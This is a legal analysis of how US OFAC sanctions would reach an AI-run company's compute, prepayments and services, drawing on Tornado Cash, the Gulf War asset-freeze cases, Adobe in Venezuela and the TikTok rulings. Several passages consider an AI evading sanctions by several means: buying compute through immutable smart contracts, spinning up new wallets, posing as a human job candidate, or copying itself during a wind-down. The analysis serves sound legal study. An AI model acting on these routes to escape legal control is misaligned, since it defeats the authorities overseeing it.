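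A smart contract is "mutable" if someone can change or disconnect it, and "immutable" if nobody can alter it, remove it or make it mutable again. Tornado Cash's developers could at first update its pools, but they gave up that ability in 2020 in what they called a "trusted setup ceremony". More than 1,100 users took part, and at least twenty smart contracts became immutable.

In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), Judge Willett wrote for a three-judge panel that these immutable contracts were not property, so OFAC couldn't block them. IEEPA doesn't define "property", so he looked at dictionaries and earlier cases and concluded that property must be something that can be owned. An owner can normally control a thing and keep others from using it, but nobody could do either with these contracts. Even under the sanctions, the North Korean hackers OFAC was worried about could withdraw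 their money.

OFAC replied that its own definition of property included contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". Willett doubted that this helped, since people could own everything on OFAC's list, but he still considered whether the pools were contracts or services.

Willett reasoned that a contract requires at least two parties. A user could send Ether to a pool, but there was nobody on the other side to accept an offer. The trial court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone who puts in money. Willett answered that a vending machine has an owner, who can restock it or unplug it. Tornado Cash's developers could not shut the pools down, even to keep North Korea out.

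Willett quoted a legal dictionary that describes a service as a commodity "in the form of human effort, such as labor, skill, or advice". The pools involved no human effort, so he saw them as tools that people use in providing a service. He also noted that a client may own the right to a lawyer's services without owning the lawyer. This comparison would help a cloud provider that wanted to rent machines set aside for a blocked customer to someone else, because on Willett's reasoning the customer's right to computing is separate from ownership of the machines.

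OFAC also argued that Tornado Cash had an interest in the pools because it profited from them. Users could hire "relayers", who paid the transaction fees for a withdrawal so that the new wallet didn't need to hold Ether already. A registry usually charged relayers a fee and passed it on to people who had locked up TORN, a Tornado Cash token. But the registry was mutable and optional, and the pools themselves paid nobody. OFAC also hadn't shown that any foreigner had locked up tokens to collect the fees.

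### What happened after the ruling

Treasury did not appeal. On March 18, 2025, it asked the trial court to limit the judgment to the immutable contracts or give it time to take Tornado Cash off the SDN List, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group. Treasury delisted the mixer three days later and told the court the case was moot. In its notice, it mentioned the "novel legal and policy issues" involved, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025).

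The six users still wanted a judgment, arguing that OFAC had never ruled out putting Tornado Cash back on the list (Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*). They won in April 2025, when the judge permanently barred Treasury from enforcing the old sanctions, according to Law360's *Joseph Van Loon et al v. Department of the Treasury et al*.

The people who built Tornado Cash are still at risk of prosecution. In August 2025 a jury convicted one of the founders, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate IEEPA (Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted of conspiring* (2025)). Prosecutors want to retry him on those two charges, and the judge has set the trial for April 26, 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*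 (2026).

Lawyers disagree on how far the appeal ruling extends. It binds only courts in the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. Sidley, in its *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2024), calls the ruling's formal effect narrow but thinks the court's reasoning weakens sanctions on other autonomous technologies. Sidley also wrote that the court had upheld the sanctions on the mutable contracts, which seems to be a mistake because the court never decided whether mutable contracts were property. Levin and colleagues treat that question as open, as did Treasury in March 2025.

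Paner thinks the ruling was wrong about both "property" and "services" and that the Supreme Court would have reversed it. Levy, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, argues that the ruling also stops OFAC from banning Bitcoin, since nobody can control the Bitcoin network or keep others off it. He adds that opponents of such a ban could sue in the Fifth Circuit. If he is right, the ruling could matter well beyond the three states in that circuit.

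Levy's argument is about the Bitcoin network, not the coins. A bitcoin in someone's wallet easily passes Willett's test because its owner can spend it and stop others from spending it. The U.S. Treasury Department has continued to target digital assets since the ruling, including the Iranian government's.

### Buying compute through self-executing code

An AI seeking to keep its compute out of OFAC's reach might try to buy it through smart contracts, the way Tornado Cash's users mixed their coins. On a decentralized compute network, smart contracts match customers with people renting out their GPUs, so no intermediary company has to take the order. The customer pays in cryptocurrency tokens, which the code holds in escrow and releases as the work gets done.

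No court seems to have ruled on such a network. Under *Van Loon*, it would probably escape blocking only in part, because customers rely on more than the code.

If the escrow code is immutable, OFAC probably can't block the code itself, at least in the Fifth Circuit. But the GPUs are in a building, and their owner can switch them off, much like the owner of Willett's vending machine. A customer who rents a GPU this way is also dealing with another person. The code may match them and handle the payment, but a court could well find a contract between them, which would be property even if the code isn't.

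Tokens in the company's own wallet are property for the same reason bitcoins are. Tokens in escrow are a little harder, because Willett remarked that nobody could control the Ether in the pools either. But a depositor could withdraw that Ether with the password. If the company can get its unspent tokens back, it probably has an interest in them.

Many networks would also need some mutable contracts, for example to fix errors or add new kinds of GPU. Tornado Cash itself kept a mutable registry. Whoever controls such a contract might be able to shut out a blocked customer, and a US person would have to.

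Suppose a company puts $60,000 in tokens into an immutable escrow contract to rent GPUs from 30 people at $2,000 each, and 12 of them live in the United States. If OFAC blocks the company, those 12 must stop renting to it, which cuts off $24,000 worth of computing. The other 18 aren't US persons, so they can continue unless their own countries forbid it, and the code will keep paying them. OFAC could threaten to sanction those 18 too for supporting a blocked person, since its usual definition of support includes "computers" and "facilities".

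The bigger obstacle for OFAC is practical, because the 12 Americans might see only a wallet address and not know that their customer is on the SDN List. OFAC can publish wallet addresses, as it did with Tornado Cash, but an AI can make a new wallet in seconds. Unlike a large cloud provider, someone renting out a spare GPU probably has no compliance department. A decentralized network might therefore protect an AI-run company fairly well, even though the company's contracts are still property. But the company might not find enough good hardware there, since the largest clusters belong to companies that want to know who is paying.

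### Whether an automated cloud service is a service

Willett's remark about human effort could cause trouble for OFAC outside cryptocurrency. When a customer rents a server from a large cloud provider, software usually takes the order, starts the machine and sends the bill. If a service requires human effort, a blocked company might argue that automated computing isn't a service and so isn't property.

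This argument would probably fail. The company has a contract with the provider, and OFAC lists contracts separately, so OFAC doesn't need to call the computing a service. The provider can also change the software, refuse a customer or cut the power, whereas the pools fell outside the definition because nobody could do any of those things. Cloud computing also takes human effort, even if none of it goes into a particular order, because people build the data centers, replace failed chips and write the software.

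The remark also wasn't essential to the decision. Willett wrote that the case could have ended once he found that nobody could own the pools, and he discussed services only to answer OFAC's argument. He accepted that the pools were tools for providing a service. He also accepted that people can own a right to services, and a cloud customer has that kind of right.

The definition of property could matter more if AIs did business with each other without any legal entity behind them. Suppose one AI pays another to write software, with the payment held in immutable code. No human effort goes into the work, and it is doubtful that the two AIs can make a contract. A court that followed *Van Loon* closely might find no contract and no service to block. But both AIs would still need machines to run on, and OFAC could target whatever arrangement each had made with the owner of those machines.

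## Money already paid: deposits, prepayments and unused credits

OFAC's rules don't clearly settle whether a provider must move a sanctioned customer's unused prepayment into a blocked account or may keep it. In the earlier example, a company paid $1.2 million for a year of computing and was added to the SDN List after three months. The provider has $900,000 for computing it hasn't delivered, and without a license it can neither deliver the computing nor refund the money.

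### What the customer still has an interest in

After paying, the company might have an interest in the cash, in the GPUs that the provider set aside for it, or in its claim to delivery or a refund.

The claim against the provider is easy to freeze. It is a contract right, so it counts as property even if it depends on future events, and freezing it doesn't require moving anything. The provider reports the claim, keeps it on the books and doesn't let anyone else take it over.

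The cash itself is harder to block. Once a payment clears, the money normally belongs to the provider, which mixes it with its other revenue and may already have spent it on chips. OFAC cannot block that cash if the AI-run company has no interest in it.

If the provider has reserved particular GPUs for a blocked customer, it might need a license to rent them to anyone else. It would also have to pay for their upkeep, because OFAC requires the owners or operators of blocked equipment to cover its costs without using blocked funds.

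That rule comes from the Federal Register's *Cyber-Related Sanctions Regulations* (2022), which also separate "funds" from other property. Only funds, including "liquidated financial obligations" (debts of a fixed amount), have to go into a blocked account. Holders of other blocked property don't have to turn it into cash unless OFAC tells them to.

The treatment of the prepayment may therefore depend largely on the refund clause. If the provider owes a proportional refund whenever it can't perform, the $900,000 looks like a fixed debt and probably belongs in a blocked account. If payments are nonrefundable, the provider owes nine months of GPU time but no money, and the company may be left with a frozen right to that time.

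No court seems to have applied these rules to cloud credits. The closest cases come from 1990, when the United States froze Iraq's assets and American manufacturers still had down payments for equipment they could no longer ship.

### The furnaces Iraq ordered

In May 1989 Consarc, a New Jersey furnace maker, agreed to sell furnaces to Iraq's Ministry of Industry and Minerals. The ministry claimed it wanted them to make prosthetics. The D.C. Circuit described the deal in *Consarc Corporation, et al. v. Iraqi Ministry, et al* (1994).

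The ministry made a down payment of $1.1 million. Another $6.4 million was due under a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents certain documents. The bank was Rafidain, which the Iraqi government owned, and the documents had to show that the furnaces had been exported to Iraq. Rafidain backed its promise by pledging $6.4 million from its account at the Bank of New York. If Consarc didn't perform, the ministry could recover its down payment under a second, "standby" letter of credit.

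Shortly before shipment, the Defense Department warned that Iraq actually wanted the furnaces for its nuclear weapons program, and the Commerce Department revoked the export licenses. Soon afterward Iraq invaded Kuwait, and on August 2, 1990, President Bush froze the Iraqi government's property. Consarc had the furnaces and the $1.1 million, but it couldn't collect the $6.4 million because it had no shipping documents.

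Consarc sued, and nobody appeared for Iraq. In April 1991 the trial court awarded Consarc the $6.4 million, declared that Iraq had no remaining interest in the down payment, and added $61 million in damages. Consarc had meanwhile sold one furnace to a Japanese company for $1.7 million. In June OFAC ordered Consarc to put that $1.7 million in a frozen account and hold the remaining goods, and ordered that nobody touch the $6.4 million.

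The trial court stuck to its view that the $6.4 million was Consarc's, reasoning that Iraq had lost any right to the money through fraud before the freeze began. The appeals court reversed in 1994. Consarc had until February 1, 1991, to present its shipping documents. If it didn't, the pledge would end and the money would go back to Rafidain, which had pledged it. Consarc hadn't presented anything by the day of the freeze, so the Iraqis still had a "contingent reversionary interest", meaning a right to get the money back if Consarc missed the deadline.

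Iraq's fraud didn't help Consarc. A bank can sometimes refuse to pay a dishonest seller under a letter of credit, but the court found no rule that a buyer's dishonesty lets an honest seller collect without documents.

The same reasoning would cover an AI-run company that backs a compute lease with money in escrow. Suppose the company puts $5 million in an ordinary escrow account, the provider draws $100,000 a month, and anything left at the end goes back to the company. If OFAC designates the company after ten months, the remaining $4 million is clearly blocked, because the provider hasn't earned it yet, though it may have been counting on the money.

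The 1994 ruling is much less useful on the down payment, because the appeals court didn't decide whether Iraq had an interest in the $1.1 million. OFAC had at most 60 days to appeal the April 1991 judgment and didn't file until September, so the court dismissed that part of the appeal.

### The price of getting the goods back

The case went back to Judge Stanley Sporkin, who thought it unfair for OFAC to freeze both the furnaces and the money meant to pay for them, especially since the government had originally approved the deal. His decision in *Consarc Corp. v. US Treasury Dept. OFAC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1994) let Consarc keep the down payment, the unsold furnace and the $1.7 million from the one it had sold. Consarc had to return the $6.4 million to a blocked account but would have a claim against that money.

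Sporkin relied partly on an OFAC rule about goods made for Iraq. The freeze could cover such goods while they were still in the factory, but the rule let the manufacturer free them if Iraq had not held title to them since the freeze began and any payment the manufacturer had received from Iraq for them went into a blocked account. OFAC said Consarc hadn't met the payment condition because it still had the $1.1 million. Sporkin replied that Iraq no longer had an interest in that money, so OFAC had no power to block it.

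The D.C. Circuit reversed the lower court's decision in December 1995, in *Consarc Corp. v. U.S. Treasury Dept., Office of Foreign Assets Control*. Judge Sentelle wrote that the rule covered every payment from Iraq, even one in which Iraq no longer had an interest. Iraq still had some interest in the goods and the transaction, and that was enough for OFAC to set conditions on releasing the goods.

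Consarc could therefore keep the $1.1 million down payment or free the furnaces, but not both. Giving up the down payment looks like the better deal, since it would release $1.7 million in cash and an unsold furnace.

The court also held that Consarc had only a general claim against Iraq, with no special right to the $6.4 million. That made it one of many claimants. *Between Iraq and a Hard Place* (Seligman, 1996), a law review article on these disputes, put Iraq's frozen assets in the United States at $1.3 billion and claims for prewar economic damages at about $80 billion. OFAC wanted to save the assets for a general settlement, which helps explain why it fought for years over a single company's contract.

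A similar rule would work quite well for compute. The provider would put the unearned $900,000 in a blocked account and could then rent the machines to someone else.

But the rule belonged to the Iraq program and covered only goods. The 2022 cyber regulations in the Federal Register contain no equivalent, so a provider holding blocked machines would have to ask OFAC for a license. Delay would also cost the provider more than it cost Consarc, because unused GPU time can't be sold later the way a furnace can.

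### The down payment OFAC couldn't block

OFAC lost a similar case in the Tenth Circuit, *Centrifugal Casting Machine Co., Inc. v. American Bank & Trust Co* (1992). Centrifugal had agreed to sell an Iraqi state agency $27,390,731 of equipment for making iron pipes. It drew ten percent of the price, about $2.7 million, as a down payment under a letter of credit and deposited the money with a bank in Tulsa. The freeze took effect before Centrifugal had delivered the equipment.

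The government argued that Iraq had an interest in the $2.7 million because it had paid for equipment it never got and could demand its money back. The court disagreed, even though it accepted that it should read Iraq's property interests broadly.

One reason was that the payment to Centrifugal came from Banca Nazionale del Lavoro, an Italian bank that had guaranteed the letter of credit, and not from Iraq. The record didn't show whether Iraq had reimbursed the bank, so Iraq may not have spent any money.

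The court also knew of no authority for giving someone with a possible breach-of-contract claim a property interest in the other party's assets before anyone has sued. This is the most useful part of the decision for a cloud provider holding a prepayment.

The rest of the court's reasoning is specific to letters of credit. Sellers use them so that they can hold the money during any dispute, and the court thought OFAC's theory would defeat this purpose. Iraq also had a standby letter of credit for recovering the down payment. Someone tried to draw on it for the Iraqi agency, but without proof that Centrifugal had failed to perform, and the letter then expired.

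This was a rare defeat for OFAC. In December 2020, a commentary on *Centrifugal Casting Machine Co Inc v. American Bank & Trust Co* described the ruling as apparently the only published federal appeals decision to reject the blocking of specific property, clearly held by an American, because the blocked party lacked a sufficient interest in it. The later Tornado Cash ruling had a different basis, since that court decided that the software wasn't property at all.

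### Fitting the cases together

The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different money. The $6.4 million in *Consarc* was still in the Iraqi bank's own account, while the $2.7 million in *Centrifugal* had already reached the seller. The 1995 *Consarc* decision is also consistent with this distinction, since the court never found that Iraq had an interest in the down payment and only let OFAC demand the money as a condition of releasing the furnaces.

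Seligman saw a similar pattern in five of the Gulf War disputes, where courts let sellers rely on an American bank's guarantee but not take frozen Iraqi money. In one case, a bank that had guaranteed payment to a seller called Semetex had to pay from its own funds, although the Iraqi collateral behind the guarantee stayed frozen. Bergerco, a Canadian food exporter, had already delivered its goods but couldn't collect from an Iraqi account in New York because the bank there had never promised to pay. Seligman thought the judges were balancing the interests of exporters, banks and the Treasury, and sometimes stretched legal doctrines to do it.

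An intermediary can also change the result. Seligman describes a machinery maker, Engel, that sold to an American middleman planning to resell to Iraq. Engel drew its ten percent down payment six days before the invasion, and the bank later demanded it back. OFAC treated the contract between the two American companies as a domestic matter, and Engel won. If an AI-run company bought its credits through an American reseller, the cloud provider might similarly hold no blocked money, leaving the reseller to deal with any blocked funds. The provider still couldn't knowingly serve the blocked company.

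None of these cases covers the most common way to buy compute, where the customer pays the provider directly with its own money. OFAC could argue that *Centrifugal* doesn't apply because there is no letter of credit to protect and no doubt about who paid. The provider could answer that the customer still has only a claim against the provider, not a share of its cash. The provider probably has the better argument if the payment is nonrefundable, but that is a guess. The outcome also depends on how far courts still defer to OFAC, since the D.C. Circuit deferred heavily and the Tenth Circuit relied on ordinary commercial law.

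OFAC is more likely to succeed in blocking a security deposit on a compute lease. The provider has to return the deposit if the customer pays its bills and damages nothing, so the customer keeps a contingent interest in a definite sum. The court in *OKKO* upheld a freeze on a refundable auction deposit even though the blocked party had a weaker claim to it than a compute customer has to a security deposit. A provider should expect to put a blocked customer's deposit in a blocked account.

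A customer's claim can also become a fixed sum of money years later, as the Ninth Circuit's *The Ministry of Defense v. Renay Frym* (2016) shows. In 1977 Cubic, an American defense company, agreed to sell Iran an air combat training system for $17 million and signed a separate contract to maintain it. Iran had paid more than $12 million by October 1978, but the Iranian revolution prevented delivery. Cubic sold the system to Canada in 1982. In 1997 arbitrators found that Cubic owed Iran $2.8 million, and an American court then confirmed the award.

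The Ninth Circuit held that this judgment was a blocked asset and that Iran's interest in it began only when the court confirmed the award in 1998, two decades after Iran had paid. Ten Americans with terrorism judgments against Iran were allowed to collect the money instead, which by then had grown to more than $9.4 million with interest and legal fees. The statute they relied on covers the blocked assets of terrorist parties, so it wouldn't normally help the victims of a company blocked for hacking.

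Prepaid credits can also expire while a company is blocked, for example if they lapse after one year and the block lasts two. In *Centrifugal*, the Tenth Circuit discussed an earlier ruling, *Itek*, in which another appeals court held that a trial court couldn't end Iran's frozen interest in a letter of credit by ruling that the letter had expired without a proper demand. The trial court in *Centrifugal* did find that Iraq's standby letter had expired, but the government hadn't appealed that finding. A cautious provider would keep the credits on its books and ask OFAC before deleting them.

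### What OFAC tells insurers

OFAC doesn't appear to have published guidance on prepaid cloud services, software or subscriptions. The closest model is its *Compliance for the Insurance Industry* (2002), a set of questions and answers that it revised in November 2024. Insurance is similar because the customer pays a premium and then receives coverage over the following months.

If OFAC blocks a policyholder, the insurer must block and report the policy. OFAC calls the policy "a blocked contract", and the insurer needs a license to pay anything under it. Premiums that arrive later must go into a blocked account. The insurer must also block any unearned premium, which is money already received for future coverage. According to Crowell & Moring's *OFAC Issues Necessary and Long-Awaited Updated Guidance for (Re)Insurance Industry* (2024), this last requirement was new to OFAC's published answers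 but matched standard practice.

If the $1.2 million had bought a year of insurance, the unearned premium after three months would be $900,000, assuming the insurer earns the premium evenly over the year. A cloud provider that followed this model would put $900,000 in a blocked account. If the customer's automatic payment for another batch of credits arrived the next day, the provider would have to block that payment too, rather than reject it.

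OFAC treats new applicants the same way. If a blocked person applies for a policy and includes a deposit, the insurer must refuse the policy and block the deposit. An AI-run company that lost its main cloud provider might try several others within minutes, paying each up front. If American providers followed the insurance model, they would block every deposit they identified, even though none of them had accepted the company as a customer.

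The guidance on group policies may help with resellers and shared accounts. When OFAC blocks one employee covered by a company's health plan, the insurer blocks only that person's part of the plan. If the insurer doesn't learn that a blocked person is covered until that person files a claim, OFAC expects it to block the coverage then. A provider that sells computing in bulk to a reseller is in a similar position. It would probably have to freeze only the blocked company's share, and only after it had reason to know that the company was one of the reseller's customers.

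OFAC also lets an insurer tell the policyholder, without a license, that it has blocked the policy and the money, and under which sanctions program. A cloud provider could presumably send the same notice.

Any of this would apply to cloud credits only by analogy, and the analogy is weakest on refunds. Someone who cancels an insurance policy early can usually get the unearned premium back, so it makes sense to say they have an interest in it. A customer with nonrefundable credits has no right to a refund. The provider could argue that it earned the money when it sold the credits and that only the right to use them is blocked.

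OFAC might not like the result, because the sanctions would give the provider a windfall. If the provider kept the $900,000 and rented the same machines to a new customer at the same price, it would collect $1.8 million for nine months of computing. It would get both the goods and the money, which is what Sporkin had complained that OFAC wanted.

Whether the money goes into a blocked account or stays with the provider, the blocked company gets no computing and no cash while the freeze lasts. The choice matters if OFAC later takes the company off the list. After four years at 4 percent interest, a blocked account that started with $900,000 would hold about $1.05 million. If the provider had kept the money, the company would have only a possibly unenforceable claim against a provider that might no longer exist. Even if the provider honored the claim in full, the company might get nine months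 of computing on four-year-old chips.

### Adobe's subscribers in Venezuela

In August 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13884, which blocked the property of the Venezuelan government. That October, Adobe announced that it would deactivate every account in Venezuela at the end of the month, including those of people who had paid for a full year. It claimed that the order banned refunds and credits as well as sales and support, according to Tom's Hardware.

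Engadget's *Adobe is blocking Venezuelan users to comply with US Executive Order* (2019) pointed out that the US executive order on Venezuela covered the government, not business with individual citizens. OFAC (2023) has since likewise said that Americans may deal with the country and people of Venezuela as long as no blocked person is involved and no other sanctions order forbids it. The government was still blocked under the order in June 2026, according to OFAC (2026).

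Adobe reversed its position on refunds within days. The Register (2019) reported that Adobe promised to repay direct customers for any period "paid and not received" and said it was asking its distributors to do the same. It still planned to close the accounts, but on October 28 it announced that the U.S. government had licensed it to keep providing its digital media products in Venezuela.

Adobe had promised the refunds almost three weeks before it announced the license, so it had presumably decided it could repay ordinary customers without one. It may have wanted the license anyway because some of its Venezuelan customers were probably government offices, which would have been hard to pick out from a list of email addresses.

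Adobe's first position, that it could not issue refunds, was wrong for a freelance designer in Caracas. It was roughly right for a Venezuelan ministry, which was a blocked person that Adobe could not have refunded without permission. An AI-run company on the SDN List would be in the same position as the ministry. Public complaints may have helped the designer, but they would not give a provider legal authority to repay a blocked company.

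After receiving the license, Adobe made up for lost prepaid time by adding 90 free days to the end of annual plans that customers had already paid for, and by giving monthly subscribers 90 free days starting on October 28. PetaPixel's *Adobe Granted License by US Gov to Keep Serving Customers in Venezuela* (2019) reported that people who had already taken refunds got the 90 days too. This cost Adobe very little, since it can serve another Photoshop user almost for free. A compute provider with a similar license would find it much harder to give back nine months on a cluster of GPUs, because another customer might be using them by then.

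## The ban on providing services to a blocked person

A blocking order would hurt an AI-run company even if the company kept no money or credits in the United States, because the order also bans Americans from providing services to the company. An American provider must cut off even a customer that has paid in full and whose programs are already running.

### What the rules ban

The Global Magnitsky rules in the Code of Federal Regulations prohibit the provision of "funds, goods, or services by, to, or for the benefit of" a blocked person. They also prohibit receiving any of these from a blocked person. Both prohibitions apply "notwithstanding any contract entered into" earlier. They cover services performed in the United States and those that US persons perform anywhere.

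Whether the ban covers a service depends on when the provider performs it, not when the customer pays for it. Suppose a company buys $500,000 of cloud credits in January and OFAC designates the company in June. The sale was legal, but if the provider runs the company's programs in July, it is providing a service to a blocked person, even though the company has already paid. Each hour that it runs them is a separate service.

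A bank likewise may not perform under an existing credit agreement with a blocked person, so it has to decline card purchases by that person even if it issued the card years earlier.

Stored files are a harder case because keeping a blocked customer's data on a disk is arguably a service, but deleting it could be a forbidden dealing in the customer's property. A cautious provider would probably shut down the customer's machines, keep a copy of everything on them, and let nobody use the copy until OFAC gave instructions.

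The provider can't get around the ban by working for free, because the rules also prohibit charitable gifts of services and technology. For example, an engineer couldn't lend the AI a server at no charge. An American consultancy also couldn't run the AI's programs on the consultancy's own cloud account, because the work would still be for the benefit of the blocked company.

The ban on receiving services would cut off the company's American income. If it earned its money by writing software, its American clients would have to stop accepting the work. They might not know whom they were dealing with, like the American firms that hired North Korean programmers. *AI and Cyber-Enabled Tools Are Changing Sanctions Compliance Risks* (Shaheen, Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports that those workers used stolen identities and AI tools to pass as ordinary candidates for remote jobs. An AI could do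 the same without a human to sit through the interview.

The ban could reach further if OFAC designated the AI itself as well as its company. Under the Global Magnitsky rules, a company isn't blocked merely because a blocked person runs it, but Americans may not negotiate with that person or enter into contracts that the person has signed. An AI on the SDN List could therefore become useless as a manager, even for companies that OFAC hadn't blocked. But OFAC would first have to show that the AI was a "person", which is doubtful.

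### Fines without fault

OFAC can fine a provider that did not know its customer was blocked. This strict liability applies to civil penalties but not criminal ones.

The maximum civil penalty is now $377,700, or twice the value of the transaction if that is greater. The dollar figure didn't rise with inflation in 2026. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains that a government shutdown prevented publication of the October 2025 price data needed to calculate the increase.

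When a computer runs around the clock, it is unclear what counts as one transaction. Suppose a provider serves a blocked customer for 30 days after the designation and delivers $100,000 worth of computing. The maximum penalty would be $377,700 if OFAC treated the month as a single transaction, but about $11.3 million if it counted each day separately. OFAC rarely asks for the maximum, but a provider's lawyers have to plan for it.

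Software companies have paid much less than that. In April 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay OFAC about $2.98 million over 1,339 apparent violations involving about $12.1 million of software and services. Most of the customers were blocked Russian companies or people in Crimea. Microsoft had often sold through resellers and didn't always know who the final customer was. Its screening also missed some companies owned by blocked persons and some names written in Cyrillic.

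The Microsoft case supports treating a sale and a later service as separate sanctions problems. OFAC's complaint covered selling licenses, activating software, and providing services from servers in the United States and Ireland.

The German software company SAP settled a similar case in April 2021, paying OFAC about $2.13 million for 190 apparent violations of the embargo on Iran. Some involved cloud subscriptions that American subsidiaries had sold to customers whose employees used them in Iran. SAP's own auditors had warned that it wasn't checking where its users were. The case involved an embargoed country rather than a blocked person, but a cloud company would use much the same controls to screen for both.

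Microsoft paid a penalty of about 25 cents for each dollar of prohibited business, partly because it had reported the violations itself. GVA Capital, which knew it was dealing with Kerimov, received the maximum penalty. A provider that finds that a customer is a blocked AI therefore has a strong reason to report it and an even stronger reason to stop serving it.

### Sanctions on the supplier

OFAC can also put a supplier on the SDN List for supporting a blocked person. The usual criterion does not explicitly require that the supplier knew about the block, although OFAC would presumably be reluctant to ruin a business over an honest mistake.

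Designation is a greater danger for foreign suppliers than for American ones. The cyber order now covers only foreign persons, so OFAC couldn't use it to designate an American cloud company, which would face fines instead. A Finnish data center might not have to obey the service ban, but it could lose its American chips, software and bank accounts if OFAC designated it.

OFAC has listed software companies. In September 2026 it named Xinbi Guarantee, a criminal organization it connected to online scams, along with Anwen Technology in Cambodia and SafeW Technology in Singapore, two firms whose business it described as computer programming. OFAC's *Transnational Criminal Organizations Designations; Counter Terrorism Designation* (2026) describes both firms as linked to Xinbi but doesn't give the legal ground for listing them, so they may have been part of the group rather than outside suppliers.

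### When an AI agent breaks the ban

An AI agent can make a prohibited transaction without any human approving it. In *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet*, Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues (2026) consider an American company whose agent pays a sanctioned wallet while carrying out a routine instruction. They expect the authorities to treat the agent as a tool and look for the people or companies behind it.

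Their analysis bases liability on control, knowledge and benefit. Control includes funding the wallet, setting the agent's permissions, and being able to stop the payment. Someone can be treated as knowing about warning signs they could have seen but didn't look at. The company that deployed the agent would usually be the most likely to face a penalty, because it funded the wallet, set the goals and expected to profit. A wallet provider might also be liable if it signed the transaction or failed to screen it.

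Civil liability is mostly easy to establish because it is strict, so OFAC doesn't need to show what the agent or anyone else intended. Criminal cases are harder, but Enzer and colleagues think prosecutors could rely on willful blindness, for example if a company knew its agent dealt with risky strangers and deliberately avoided screening them.

Lawyers at a firm that advises such companies made these predictions before any enforcement action of this kind. But their basic point seems right. A cloud provider whose sign-up page automatically accepts a blocked customer has still provided the service, just as if a salesperson had taken the order.

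An AI-run company might have no human deployer to blame. If a person set up the company, funded its wallet and collects the profits, that person fits the test well. If the only human involved lent their name for $500, that person fits the test poorly and the company itself fits it better. OFAC could fine the company, and it can penalize foreigners who cause Americans to break the rules. But a fine would have little effect on a company that had already lost its assets, so the provider would remain the most useful target.

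Enzer and colleagues recommend that agents stop and ask a human when they see a warning sign. This could work for an ordinary company's purchasing agent, but it doesn't protect against an AI that is trying to avoid sanctions or whose company has no human to ask.

### Lawyers and time to wind down

An AI-run company could still hire an American lawyer to challenge its designation. The general license for legal work covers court cases, advice on complying with US law, and representation before OFAC.

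Paying the lawyer could be difficult. The general license covers fees paid from funds that originate outside the United States and aren't controlled by a US person. A company with all its wealth in American compute would have no such funds. It could ask OFAC for a specific license to pay from blocked money, but that might not help if its property were nonrefundable credits instead of cash.

The AI might also be unable to talk to its lawyer after the provider shuts it down. The general license lets lawyers pay for related services, such as expert witnesses and private investigators. A lawyer could argue that running the AI for an hour so it can give instructions is also a related service, but a provider would probably want a specific license before switching the machines back on.

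OFAC sometimes issues a wind-down license, which gives everyone a limited time to end their business with a newly blocked company. When it sanctioned the Russian aluminum producer Rusal in April 2018, it gave Americans about two months to wind down existing contracts and required payments for Rusal's benefit to go into blocked accounts. OFAC extended the deadline several times and took Rusal off its sanctions list in January 2019.

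Wind-down licenses mainly protect the people who depend on the blocked company. OFAC might grant one to an AI-run company that handled payroll for thousands of small businesses, but probably not to one funded by stolen cryptocurrency. OFAC might also hesitate to grant a license because a few weeks of lawful computing would give the AI time to copy itself or move its business elsewhere.

OFAC doesn't issue these licenses automatically. In July 2025 it wrote six general licenses into its rules on the International Criminal Court (ICC), including ones for legal services, emergency medical care and bank charges. None of the six allowed a general wind-down. One covered software updates, but only for medical devices that a blocked individual uses personally.

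### Information and personal messages

Some exceptions come from IEEPA itself, so OFAC can't remove them. One protects personal communications that don't transfer anything of value. A human could probably send the AI an email, since the exception covers the human's own message. The exception would be much less useful for buying a month of GPU time, which has value and isn't a message.

The exemption for informational materials is more promising because it stops the President from regulating their import or export even "indirectly". An AI-run company could argue that computing is how it receives and sends information.

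The best precedents for this argument are the TikTok rulings of 2020. That August, President Trump used IEEPA to order a ban on transactions with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. The Commerce Department then listed services that American companies would have to stop providing, including app-store distribution and internet hosting. The government said it was regulating business deals, not what people posted.

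In September 2020 Carl Nichols, a federal judge in Washington, stopped the app-store ban from taking effect. He thought TikTok was likely to win because its videos were informational materials and the ban would indirectly stop people from sharing them. He also thought the ban probably interfered with personal communications. Three people who made TikTok videos had also sued, and in October Wendy Beetlestone, a federal judge in Philadelphia, blocked the remaining restrictions in their case, including the one on hosting. Nichols blocked those restrictions too in December.

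The hosting ruling helps AI-run companies that publish. Lawyers for a popular AI-run news site or video channel could argue that cutting off its servers would indirectly ban its articles or videos. But both judges made only preliminary rulings, and President Biden revoked the order in June 2021 before an appeals court could decide the question. TikTok also had about 100 million American users, and sharing videos was the app's purpose. A company that used its servers to break into crypto wallets would have a far weaker case, even if it also published a blog.

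Courts would have to limit how broadly they read the TikTok rulings. Nearly every company has a website, so a broad reading would let almost any blocked company keep its hosting.

The exception would be less likely to cover answers from a commercial AI model. Under OFAC's rules on Iran, it doesn't cover informational materials that don't fully exist at the time of the transaction. The government similarly argued in the ICC litigation that the exception covers standardized materials in wide circulation but not "bespoke" ones. A model produces each answer on request, so on this view selling answers to a blocked company is more like consulting for it than selling it a book.

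The law is less clear for existing software. A blocked company might have a decent argument for downloading model weights from a public website. Its argument would be weaker for custom software, or for software subject to Commerce Department export controls, which OFAC's Iran rules treat separately. Those rules also exclude leasing telecommunications capacity to carry data, and OFAC could make the same argument about leasing GPUs. Since *Loper Bright*, a provider can't be sure that a court would accept OFAC's readings.

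### Free speech and the ICC sanctions

Americans have successfully challenged the service ban in several cases about the International Criminal Court (ICC), which prosecutes war crimes and similar offenses. In February 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14203, which sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, and allowed the government to sanction others involved in the court's cases against Americans and Israelis. The order banned services to Khan in nearly the same words as the Global Magnitsky rules.

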